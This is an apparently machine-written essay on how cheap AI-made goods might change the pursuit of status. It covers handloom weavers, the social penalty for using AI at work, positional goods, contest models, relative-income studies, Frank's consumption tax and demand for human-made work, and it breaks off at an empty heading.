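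Most of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings came before the power loom was common. In 1820 there were still about seventeen handloom weavers for every power loom, yet their pay had already dropped by almost two-thirds. Earlier machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, which created a great demand for weavers. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so many newcomers took it up, and discharged soldiers joined them after 1815. Weavers were therefore no longer scarce by the time the power loom ended their trade.

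Something similar could happen to programmers or translators. A machine that lets beginners do passable work can lower the standing of experts years before it can replace them, because employers have many more people to choose from.

The weavers were also slow to leave the trade, and their numbers held steady through the 1820s while their pay kept falling. Many lived far from other work, and E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), stressed how much they disliked giving up their independence for factory discipline. Losing income together may have made the loss easier to bear, but they still petitioned Parliament for help. They could remember what they used to earn and see how other trades were doing.

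### How people judge colleagues who use AI

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether esteem at work depends on how people do their work as well as on what they produce. They ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, people expected others to think them lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.

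The second experiment showed that they were right to worry. Participants rated employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who had help from other sources or no help at all. In the third experiment, participants made hiring choices with real incentives to choose well. Those who did not use AI were less likely to hire someone who did, according to the researchers' summary in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024).

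*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code after being told that another engineer had written it either with or without AI. Reviewers who thought the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

These findings count against the simplest version of the objection to the chess analogy. Even in programming, where employers need the result, colleagues also judge the person behind it. The lower ratings of competence may be partly reasonable, since code written with AI reveals less about what its author could do alone. This explains less well the larger penalty on women and older workers, since the code gave reviewers no more reason to doubt them than anyone else.

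If the penalty comes mainly from people who don't use AI, it should shrink as more of them start, and someone who refuses to use AI might then look slow or stubborn. For now, it gives people a reason to hide their AI use. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, says that some employees conceal it altogether. Mathematicians deciding whether to disclose AI use in a paper face the same temptation.

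A low rating for one engineer doesn't imply a low rating for the profession. Studies that track whether occupations exposed to AI are losing prestige are hard to find, and any change may take years to show up. In a 1964 study, Robert Hodge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between Americans' ratings of occupations in 1947 and 1963. People could therefore keep ranking doctors and lawyers near the top long after those jobs had changed. The Tsimane hunters were still respected in a village where influence now came from schooling, which suggests the same kind of delay.

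### Responsibility, trust and care

Defenders of the professions reply that people esteem a doctor for more than correct diagnoses. A doctor takes responsibility for a decision, keeps a patient's secrets and stays with the patient when treatment fails. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) argues similarly that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if a machine did some of the work. Publishers who refuse to list AI as an author reason in much the same way.

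Bjerre's medical example is a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians. When they had AI as a second opinion, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, and they remained responsible for the decisions. This is good evidence that doctors can use a machine without handing decisions over to it, but it doesn't show whether patients admire them as much as before.

The reply is strongest where the professional can still understand and overrule the machine, which is also Bjerre's condition. A doctor who signs off diagnoses without being able to check them carries an expert's liability without exercising expert judgement. Patients might accept that for a while, particularly if the law requires a human signature. But the law can change, and a company can offer to pay for its machine's mistakes. A business that buys a translated contract with a guarantee has little need for a translator to answer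 for the text.

Care and trust have also done little to raise an occupation's rank. Americans have named nursing the most honest and ethical profession in almost every Gallup poll on the subject since 1999, yet doctors have more prestige and far more pay. Childcare workers are responsible for other people's children but rank low on the usual prestige scales. People tend to give the highest rank to work that combines responsibility with rare expertise, and AI makes that expertise less rare. Some patients will still want a human, as some buyers of other services do, but they can want a person's company without deferring to that person's knowledge.

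Fewer people may also be needed to take responsibility for the work. If one doctor can be responsible for the diagnoses that ten doctors used to make, that doctor might be more respected than any of the ten were. The other nine would have to compete for the one job or earn esteem in some other way.

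## Why relative standing stays scarce when goods become cheap

If machines make diagnoses, translations and software cheap, everyone can have more of them, including the people who used to sell them. But only one person can rank first, however much machines produce. The economist Fred Hirsch worked out the consequences in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), after three decades in which ordinary families in rich countries had acquired cars, washing machines and foreign holidays.

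Hirsch distinguished a material economy from a positional one, in which "what each of us can achieve, all cannot" (quoted in Xiao 2025, *Allocating Positional Goods*). Factories can keep making more washing machines, but growth does not add lakeside plots or senior jobs, and a quiet suburb stops being quiet once enough people can afford to move there. People therefore spend much of their extra money bidding up the price of the same places.

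Education was one of Hirsch's main examples. If employers hire the best-qualified applicants first, the value of a degree depends on how many other applicants have a better one. When all the applicants spend another year studying, their ranking stays the same. Hirsch compared this to a crowd standing on tiptoe, in which nobody sees any better, though the comparison leaves out whatever the applicants learned in that year.

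Robert Frank of Cornell University took the argument further in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), which also covers how people choose the groups they compare themselves with. He argued that people compete hardest over things where rank matters most, such as houses, and cut back on savings, free time and safety at work to do so. Each household's choice makes sense given what the others do, but together they end up in a positional arms race.

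Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) describes research in which people preferred a $300,000 house in a city where the median was $200,000 to a $400,000 house where the median was $600,000. This preference need not come from envy. It could instead come from parents wanting their children in the better schools, since not every child can go to an above-average one. A family that refuses to bid for a house near one keeps its money but gets a worse school. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that other people's spending often does large, tangible harm of this kind, as well as hurting feelings.

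Frank (2005) also suggests why people might care about rank for its own sake. Even in the worst famines there was some food, and those with more resources than others got it, so natural selection would have favoured people who strove to be ahead. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the argument about schools doesn't depend on it.

### A contest for one prize

Economists often describe such rivalry with a model from Gordon Tullock. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and a rival's chance of winning equals his or her share of the total. Nobody gets the money back. If one rival spends x and the others together spend Y, that rival expects to gain

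V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². It is worth spending more until V·Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1, the cost of that unit. Equal rivals all spend the same, so Y = (n − 1)x, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

With ten rivals and a prize worth 100, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 10.

| | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
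|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rivals, prize worth 100 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 10 rivals, prize worth 200 | 18 | 180 | 2 |
| 100 rivals, prize worth 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

If the ten had drawn lots, each would have expected 10. Doubling the prize doubles the spending and changes no one's chance of winning. The rivals end up slightly better off, but they spend 90 of the extra 100 on the contest. If AI makes people richer, they will probably be willing to pay more for a top place, which would raise V.

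Making it easier to compete does not help either. If a program halves the work of writing an application, rivals each send twice as many and do as much work as before. Harvard had about 57,000 applicants for the class that entered in 2023, more than four times as many as around 1990, for a class of similar size. Online forms probably contributed by making it easy to apply to many universities at once.

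A machine that helps weaker competitors catch up can make matters worse, because evenly matched rivals spend more on competing. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If one of them gets four times as much out of every unit spent, the formula, adjusted for this, gives only 16 each, because the weaker rival has less reason to try and the stronger one has less to fear. Early chess computers narrowed the gaps between players, which, under this model, would raise the effort they put in.

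The exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that the number of rivals is fixed, that they all value the prize equally, that they care about average winnings and not about risk, and that their spending has no other use. Real competitors can also drop out or agree to limit their spending. In laboratory versions of the game, however, people usually spend more than the formula predicts.

The waste from competing for position also depends on whether people compete with money or with time. When two families bid up the price of a house, the seller gets the money and can spend it on something else, so the price of a house on the best street can rise a long way with little loss to society as a whole. Competition for a university place that is not sold can be very wasteful, because two candidates may each spend 500 hours memorising facts that neither will use again, and nobody gets those hours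 back.

### Spending as a game of status

Most people compete for a place in a ranking rather than for a single prize. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models people who divide their income between a visible good, such as a car, and everything else. They care about what they consume and about how their car ranks against other people's. In equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing only their own choice, each person spends more on the car than they would if rank did not matter. But richer people still buy better cars, so everyone has the rank their income would have given them anyway.

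In the model, almost everyone in a richer society spends more on the visible good, and people are worse off at each level of income. Someone on $50,000 has more people above them in a rich country than in a poor one, and has to spend more to keep ahead of the people below. This comparison holds income fixed, though. Someone whose income rises along with everyone else's keeps the same rank and may still be better off. The result is worst for a person whose income stays the same while AI makes others richer.

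Greater equality can also make competition fiercer. In a working paper of the same title, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) find that people on lower incomes in a more equal society spend more on conspicuous consumption and are worse off. If ten households have incomes spaced $10,000 apart, overtaking a neighbour takes a lot of money, so few try. If the gaps are only $1,000, a slightly better car is enough, and everyone has to guard against being overtaken. This result, too, compares people on the same income in more and less equal societies. But redistribution usually raises the incomes of the poorest, which can more than make up for the extra spending.

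This second result depends on people caring only about their rank. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) models people who also care how far behind they are. More inequality can then lower welfare at every income and raise visible spending at most incomes, which is nearly the reverse of the second result. If only rank matters, a billionaire's second yacht changes nothing for the middle class, because their ranks stay the same. Hopkins points out that some studies have found that the rich do influence what everyone else spends, which the rank model cannot explain.

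Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, compared seven such models in an experiment. Participants earned money by doing a task, then chose how much of it to spend on digital decals, whose only function was to be visible to the rest of their group. In later rounds, they could see what the others had bought and revise their own purchase.

Spending on decals rose roughly one for one with the group's average. Spending was higher when participants could see who had bought what, but it persisted when the others were anonymous. If people had cared only about rank, they should have bought just slightly more than someone else in the group, but they seldom did. In the best-fitting model, people compare themselves with each peer separately, mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and care less about each further step as the gap widens.

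Other evidence suggests that people care about rank. The University of Vermont summarises a later survey by the economist Sara Solnick with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses", meaning that people want to be a little better off than their neighbours. People may say they want one thing but buy another in a laboratory. The question is still open, and how much a small, very rich group would disturb everyone else depends on the answer.

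Freer and colleagues also found that decal spending was largely unrelated to how much a participant had earned. If that held outside the laboratory, higher incomes alone would not make people spend more on status, but small differences in earnings during one session are poor evidence of how people would spend in a society whose income has tripled.

### Cheap goods and smaller circles

Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, point out that technology does not reduce the time friendship requires. A factory can halve the labour that goes into a car, but someone who halves the time they spend with a friend becomes a worse friend.

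In their model people differ in ability and form groups with others of similar ability. Members of a group help each other and do not compare themselves with one another. They do compare themselves with outsiders, taking pride in having more and envying those who have less trouble getting it. Admitting a less able person brings another friend, but the ablest member loses the pride of being ahead of that person. The size of group at which the two balance is

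N = (α − λ)/(βπ(1 − γ)),

where α is the value of relationships, λ the output people give up for them, β productivity, π the strength of pride, and γ the share of goods that are not positional. If productivity doubles, groups shrink by half. The reason is that higher productivity widens the gap in goods between more and less able people, which makes it more rewarding to treat the less able as outsiders.

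Growth then gives people more useful goods, but they lose friends and spend more of their lives comparing themselves with strangers. Bosworth and Snower calculate that growth lowers welfare when the non-positional share of goods falls below about 0.64, and they cite estimates that positional goods make up at least a fifth of consumption.

The 0.64 figure is not reliable. With λ set to zero, their threshold is αN/β multiplied by (ε + π)/2π, where ε is the strength of envy and π is the strength of pride. They put αN/β at 1.42, based partly on a survey-derived estimate that an average Briton's relationships are worth £172,019 a year. Their figures for envy and pride make the other term 1.375. The threshold is then 1.95, but a share cannot exceed 1, so growth would be harmful whatever people bought. The model shows how growth could lower welfare, but it doesn't show that any real economy has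 reached that point.

The evidence that social circles are shrinking is also disputed. Bosworth and Snower rely on a study in which Americans discussed personal matters with about a third fewer people in 2004 than in 1985. The sociologist Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that the drop was probably an artefact of the survey.

AI might not have the effect that productivity has in the model, where groups shrink because the more able pull further ahead in goods. If AI instead raised everyone's output by the same amount, the gaps and the groups would stay the same size. And if people came to accept AIs as friends, as the forum essay on life after AGI predicts, companionship would become plentiful too.

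### Evidence that people mind what others earn

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. People cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in holidays.

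The contrast with holidays fits Frank's claim that people sacrifice leisure to compete over other things. But the choices were hypothetical and the respondents were unusual. Some may also have doubted that prices would stay the same in a city where everyone else was twice as rich.

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) matched a national survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed twice between 1987 and 1994, to average earnings in their local areas. People with a given income reported being less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered reported happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income, and the effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours.

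People choose where to live, so unhappier people might have ended up in richer places. The last result makes that less likely, because such sorting would not obviously affect mainly sociable neighbours. However, *Reference Income & Well-Being*, a newer, unsigned analysis of 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017, finds a much weaker pattern. On a ten-step ladder, middle earners rated their lives 0.13 points lower in the richest tenth of counties than in the poorest. Low earners rated theirs 0.06 points higher, and high earners showed almost no difference. Counties are large, and rich ones often have better hospitals and parks, which could hide some of the harm from comparing oneself with richer neighbours.

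*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) has the best design, which does not rely on where people lived. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of California's public employees online. The researchers e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed all staff a few days later. They matched 6,411 replies to salary records. The e-mail raised use of the site from about 20% to nearly 50%, and at the one campus where they asked, 87% of new users had looked up colleagues in their own department.

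Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who received the e-mail were about a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied. The share who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about 20%. Only some recipients visited the site because of the e-mail, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. People paid above the median became no happier. Rank within the department predicted these reactions better than the size of the pay gap, which is the opposite of what the decal experiment suggests.

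The e-mail changed nobody's pay. Low earners who cared only about their own prospects might even have been pleased to learn that their department could pay more. But learning that they earn less than their colleagues can also make people feel that their employer has treated them unfairly, which is not quite the same as losing standing among colleagues. The satisfaction measure included a question about fairness, so it may have captured both reactions. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, though a second group who got an e-mail about a different website helped the researchers check whether this had distorted the results.

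Here the low-paid lost satisfaction and nobody gained any, whereas in a zero-sum contest the high-paid would have gained what the low-paid lost. If this is typical, making ranks more visible lowers overall satisfaction even when the ranks stay the same.

### The dispute over income and happiness

These studies matter more if people's happiness depends on how their income compares with others'. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans had not become happier on average as the country grew richer. Both findings would make sense if people compare their incomes with other people's, because growth cannot raise everyone's relative income.

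Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied than people in poorer ones, by about as much as the gap between richer and poorer people within a country would predict. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries grew richer, though the United States was an exception. If they are right, satisfaction depends mostly on absolute income, and cheaper goods should keep making people happier. In their data, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount and each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

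Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) used a Dutch lottery as another test. Each week the lottery picked a postcode at random, paid everyone there who had bought a ticket, and also gave away a BMW. Neighbours who had not bought tickets were no less happy afterwards, but they spent more on cars. People can apparently join in competitive spending without feeling worse, so happiness surveys would miss part of the harm this competition does. But the neighbours may also have bought cars because seeing the winners' new ones reminded them that their own were old.

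Some comparisons also please people, as when someone whose neighbour gets rich sees it as a sign of good times ahead. Hopkins (2008), in *Inequality, Happiness and Relative Concerns*, surveyed the theories and found that even models in which a rise in others' income always makes a person less happy can link more inequality to more happiness. A correlation between a country's inequality and its happiness is therefore weak evidence of how strongly people compare themselves with others.

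This affects how much people mind missing out on places at the top, but not Hirsch's point that those places are limited. Someone who no longer needs a good job to live comfortably might care little about losing one, unless the job also determined where their children went to school.

### When rivalry produces something useful

In Tullock's formula, all spending is lost, but competitors often produce things other people want. In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, Will Wilkinson says that Frank sees little in positional competition except waste and hurt feelings. Wilkinson prefers the older view of Adam Smith and David Hume, that the desire for status drives people to work in ways that raise living standards, provided institutions direct it toward useful ends.

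If each unit of effort in the ten-person contest gave outsiders half a unit of benefit, the 90 units spent would give them 45. If each gave them more than one unit of benefit, the rivalry would be worth having. This is true when scientists race to develop a vaccine, but not when people bid for a personalised number plate.

Xiao compares university admission by merit and by lottery from the applicants' point of view. In Xiao's model, where applicants compete through effort, a lottery leaves them better off on average if very high ability is rare enough. If exceptional applicants are relatively common, merit admission is better on average because those applicants gain so much from being able to stand out. A lottery also becomes less attractive if studying makes people more useful to others.

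AI could weaken this defence of rivalry. Mathematicians who competed to prove theorems also gave everyone else the theorems. When a machine can prove the same theorem in an hour, other people gain less from the competition, even if the mathematicians try just as hard. More of their effort would then only decide who ranks where. They might still enjoy it, and people who love a contest do not mind the hours they put into it. But a student who crams for an entrance exam in a subject that machines have mastered may get neither a useful skill nor much pleasure from it.

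### Frank's progressive consumption tax

Frank proposes treating positional spending like pollution. A factory that pays for each tonne of waste has a reason to produce less and can choose how. Frank would replace the income tax with a tax on households' annual spending, calculated as income minus savings. A household that earned $300,000 and saved $80,000 would pay tax on $220,000, less a standard deduction. The rate would rise steeply with spending and could exceed 100% at the top.

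The contest model shows why such a tax might work. With a tax of 100%, each of the ten rivals still pays 9 in total, but half of it goes to the government instead of into the contest. The rivals' ranks stay the same, and the government raises 45 for public use. Similarly, if every rich family built a house a third smaller, the houses would still rank in the same order by size.

It is less certain that people would respond as Frank expects. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) noted that economists had recommended such taxes to reduce inequality, but that there was no direct experimental evidence that less inequality would increase saving. A tax can also make a luxury more desirable if part of its appeal is that few people can afford it. Bosworth and Snower cite work in which demand for status goods can fall or rise when their price increases.

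Government efforts to cut wasteful spending on status may not benefit the rich either. Hopkins shows that if everyone enjoys outdoing those below them, a planner could cut this spending in a way that leaves everybody better off. But in a version where people envy those above them and feel compassion for those below, correcting the waste makes the rich worse off. Hopkins compares them to an upstream factory that pollutes a river but doesn't use the dirty water. Such a factory has no selfish reason to accept a charge for polluting.

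A tax on personal spending also has practical problems. People would have to report their savings accurately, and could avoid the tax by spending abroad. Retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings would pay tax again when they spent them. India and Sri Lanka tried taxes on personal spending in the late 1950s and soon abandoned them. In 1995 US senators Sam Nunn and Pete Domenici proposed a tax that exempted savings, but Congress did not pass it.

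The tax would also fall on expensive things that have little to do with rank, such as care for a disabled relative, unless the law exempted them. People would pay no tax on wealth while they kept it, so they could still compete over who had the most. Much of the competition over skill also takes more time than money, and a chess player who spends ten hours a day memorising openings would owe no tax on that time.

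## Human-made goods and services as marks of status

If machines make most things cheap, a full wardrobe or a well-equipped kitchen will no longer set one household above another. Human time will stay scarce, because everyone still has only 24 hours a day. Some economists therefore expect people who want status to spend more of their money on human-intrinsic goods, which buyers value partly because a human provides them. A live concert is an obvious example, while a haircut counts only if the customer would turn down an equally good cut from a robot.

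Status can shift to human-made goods and services only if people want human work even when a machine's work is as good, and only if onlookers can tell which is which.

### Veblen's two spoons

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a handmade silver spoon worth ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one worth ten to twenty cents. The silver spoon works no better, and often worse, but its owner finds it more beautiful. Veblen thought the owner's pleasure in it would drop at once by 80 or 90% if it turned out to be an imitation that only a trained eye could tell from handwork. He concluded that most of the pleasure people attribute to such an object's beauty comes from believing it is expensive.

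The 80 or 90% was a guess, and the comparison mixes material with labour, since silver costs more than aluminium whoever shapes it. But Veblen also argued, about labour alone, that handwork is a wasteful way to make a spoon and so shows that the owner can afford waste. Buyers recognise handwork by its irregularities, which must be small enough that the maker doesn't look clumsy but large enough that the spoon doesn't look machine-made. Veblen remarked that John Ruskin and William Morris, who championed handicraft, could praise roughness only because machines had made perfection cheap. Similarly, nobody thought candles elegant when they were the cheapest light, but thirty years later well-bred people preferred them at dinner to gas or electricity.

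On this theory, human work should gain status wherever AI makes flawless work cheap. A slightly uneven drawing, for example, might become a mark of rank. But the theory also implies that a machine-made object would signal status just as well if it cost enough.

Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* argues that Veblen misjudged his spoons, because people also value human creations for the deliberate labour and expertise in them. Veblen wrote that skilled workmanship pleases people in itself, but he thought modern consumers would keep approving of it only if it was also expensive. The two views lead to different predictions when human work is cheap. A scarf that a neighbour knitted and that cost almost nothing should impress people if they value the labour itself, but not if they value the expense.

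### A machine that makes everything free

An economist and a political philosopher in Naples have taken the argument to its extreme by imagining a machine that makes any product and provides most services at no cost.

In the first phase, only some people have one. They use it for the most popular goods, whose prices fall to nothing, while everything else becomes relatively more expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in 1800, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker now produces far more, so concerts become relatively expensive. Employers may want fewer workers during this phase because labour costs more.

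In the second phase everyone has a machine. Designer trainers no longer impress anyone, because every neighbour can have the same pair. People who want to stand out look for goods and services that take up another person's time. They cannot offer goods in exchange, because the worker has a machine too, so they ultimately trade their own time. They still need money to do this, because a tailor, for example, may not want an hour of a particular customer's time. The two scholars conclude that paid work would survive, along with inequality between people whose time is in demand and those whose time is not.

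Original Van Goghs and stretches of coast would remain scarce, as human time would, because the machine cannot produce more of them. But it could copy a handmade shirt down to the uneven stitches. The two scholars mention shirtmakers that will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt. They take this as a sign that people value handwork, but it also suggests that a cheap imitation can achieve much of the effect. They accept that the argument would fail if the machine could replicate human beings, though a robot that everyone took for a human might be enough.

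AI would not make status more plentiful. Every hour of service that one person buys is an hour that another person sells. If all hours had the same price, nobody could receive more hours of service than they gave. To get ahead, a person has to sell an hour for enough to buy several hours of other people's time, and those people then receive less than they give. Competition for human time is therefore about as zero-sum as competition for houses on the best street. Performances are a partial exception, because ten thousand people can share one singer's evening, but attending then distinguishes each of them less.

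### What people pay for something others cannot have

The thought experiment assumes that people want things partly because others cannot have them. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments that test this assumption.

In the first, 118 people sat in groups of four, six or eight and could offer up to $15 for a T-shirt designed for the study. The experimenter drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more got a shirt at that price, so participants were not competing with each other. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from bidding. The median offer was $5 in those groups and $2.50 in the others. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, has since described this as a rough doubling, but the paper reports an overall rise of nearly 50%. A median based on a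 few dozen offers can vary a lot by chance.

In a later online experiment, Imas and Madarász asked 100 people what they would pay for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, first if everyone could buy it and then if only a random 60 of them could. Their offers also rose by 50%. In another study, 446 participants offered more as the number of others who might be excluded increased, but not when they knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. This fits the researchers' explanation that people enjoy having what others want and cannot get. Imas told Chicago Booth that exclusion lets a buyer feel dominant over another group.

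The online studies were anonymous, so buyers had no reason to expect anyone to admire them for owning the print. They seem to have paid for a private pleasure in exclusivity rather than for status, and whatever people pay for esteem would come on top of that. Machines can also make T-shirts and prints by the thousand, so a company could create the same exclusivity without human labour by limiting a product to fifty copies.

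*What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Imas, describes a newer experiment that does compare human work with AI work. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. Human-made art gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, while AI-generated art gained only 21%. Imas's explanation is that anything made with AI feels reproducible, however few copies exist. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error. If the figures are right, exclusivity still adds value to AI-generated art, but about half as much in percentage terms.

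### How human work could take nearly all spending

A taste for human work need not be strong to have a large effect on the economy. The economist Philip Trammell shows why in an essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human labour. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human labour at most 1. People could live very well without any human services.

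Each extra unit adds less than the one before. Another unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K), and another unit of labour adds e^(−L). Prices should be proportional to these amounts, because otherwise buyers could do better by switching from one to the other. Spending is quantity times price, so labour's share of all spending is

Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)).

The table holds L at 1, since the number of hours people can work does not grow, and increases K.

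| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Relative spending on machine-made goods | Relative spending on labour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

At K = 10, people get about 94% of their satisfaction from machine-made goods but spend only 1% of their money on them, because those goods are almost free. They spend the rest on concerts, personal service and whatever else requires a human.

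Human labour is also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services. People below that level may still sell their time to richer people, but would have only machines to serve them.

The formula does not involve status and works equally well if people simply enjoy live music. Rivalry could strengthen the effect. The formula assumes that each additional hour of human service is worth less than the last, but someone competing for rank may want more hours because a neighbour has bought some.

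### Why labour's share may fall anyway

Trammell thinks labour's share of income will probably approach zero in the long run, though wages may still rise in absolute terms.

One reason is that many other things will stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. Some machine-made goods can also keep their value because people use them to compete with each other. If both sides in a lawsuit double the number of AI lawyers they use, neither gains an advantage, but cutting back alone would be risky. Spending on such contests could absorb much of the money that, under the formula, would go to musicians. Trammell points out that mining makes up 1.2% of the US economy, slightly more than the 1.1% from arts, entertainment and recreation combined.

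Human services also take up their buyers' time. To show the effect, Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on a human-intrinsic good and N is the quality of machine-made goods. Time spent with machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), and time spent with a human is worth 1. With N = 1.5 and K = 2, the first is about 1.3, so people would spend no time on human services even if these were free. Trammell compares this to films, on which people spend more in total than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

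The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the first hour with a human is worth no more than the hundredth. If the first is special, people will keep some human company however good the machines get. Gardeners and handmade tables also take up none of the buyer's time. Trammell replies that handmade furniture takes up room that a more comfortable, better-looking piece could fill. That matters to someone buying for comfort, but much less to someone buying for status, since status goods like Veblen's silver spoon were often less useful than the ordinary kind.

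Trammell's best argument is that new inventions give people other things to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people can only want so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and predicted that as these became plentiful, people would spend nearly all their income on songs. That never happened, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original has kept its identity, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as companies introduced other drinks. AI could speed up the invention of new goods and services.

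These precedents come from a world in which machines could not do most human work, so they may not hold once machines can. Trammell concedes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch engines, and that no invention may ever replace Lionel Messi. But he thinks status-seeking will eventually favour machines, because some rich people will compete more through what they invest in than through what they consume.

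### Imas's narrower forecast

Imas predicts that as AI makes standard products cheap, people in rich countries will shift their spending and jobs towards a "relational sector", in which the human provider is part of what the customer wants. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. He expects such work to keep labour's share of income well above zero, but does not claim that the share must rise or even hold steady.

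Imas's main evidence is the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent their extra income elsewhere. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Richer households already spend a larger share of their money on human services. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

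In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that the spending of today's rich is an unreliable guide to future spending. The rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers. Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, which partly supports each of them. It found that richer households favour labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income has fallen anyway as new technology expanded the uses of machines.

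Imas's examples also include many jobs that exist for reasons other than status. He counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational work, but patients hire nurses largely because no machine can yet do the job. We can't infer from his figure how many people would keep their jobs once robots could do them. Starbucks, which he presents as an early sign, tried more automation, decided it was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats, neither of which has much to do with status.

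Human work can become a greater source of status even if labour does not keep a large share of income. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1% of the US economy, yet many of the people Americans most admire work in them. If Trammell is right about labour's share and people still prize human work, a few makers and performers could hold a great deal of status while very few others earn a living that way.

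### Whether buyers pay for human work

People say they prefer human work. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a similar preference. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes listeners who prefer AI music until they learn that AI made it.

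People who rate human-made work more highly don't always pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish reading it.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the same indifference in a market for simple computer games, based on three studies with 1,025 participants. Some people designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI model designed others by instructing the same agent without human help. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the humans'. Professional designers and other creative workers did not beat the AI either. Across the studies, buyers paid 6.8 cents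 more for the AI's games if they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more if they did. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference.

This is good evidence against a general taste for human involvement, but weaker evidence about status. Each buyer played alone for about a minute and had nothing to show anyone else. The human games were also not handmade in any strong sense, since an AI had written the code. Human origin might have mattered more in Imas and Mandel's study because guests can see a print hanging on a wall. An experiment could test this directly by varying whether other people can see the purchase.

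A "human-made" label may also add value mainly by contrast with AI-made work. In research described by Columbia Business School, participants in one exercise valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, but the human label added value only when AI-labelled work was shown alongside it. If that holds in shops, human-made work should gain prestige as AI-made work becomes more common, and the label will add little value in a gallery that sells only human-made work.

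### Whether anyone can tell

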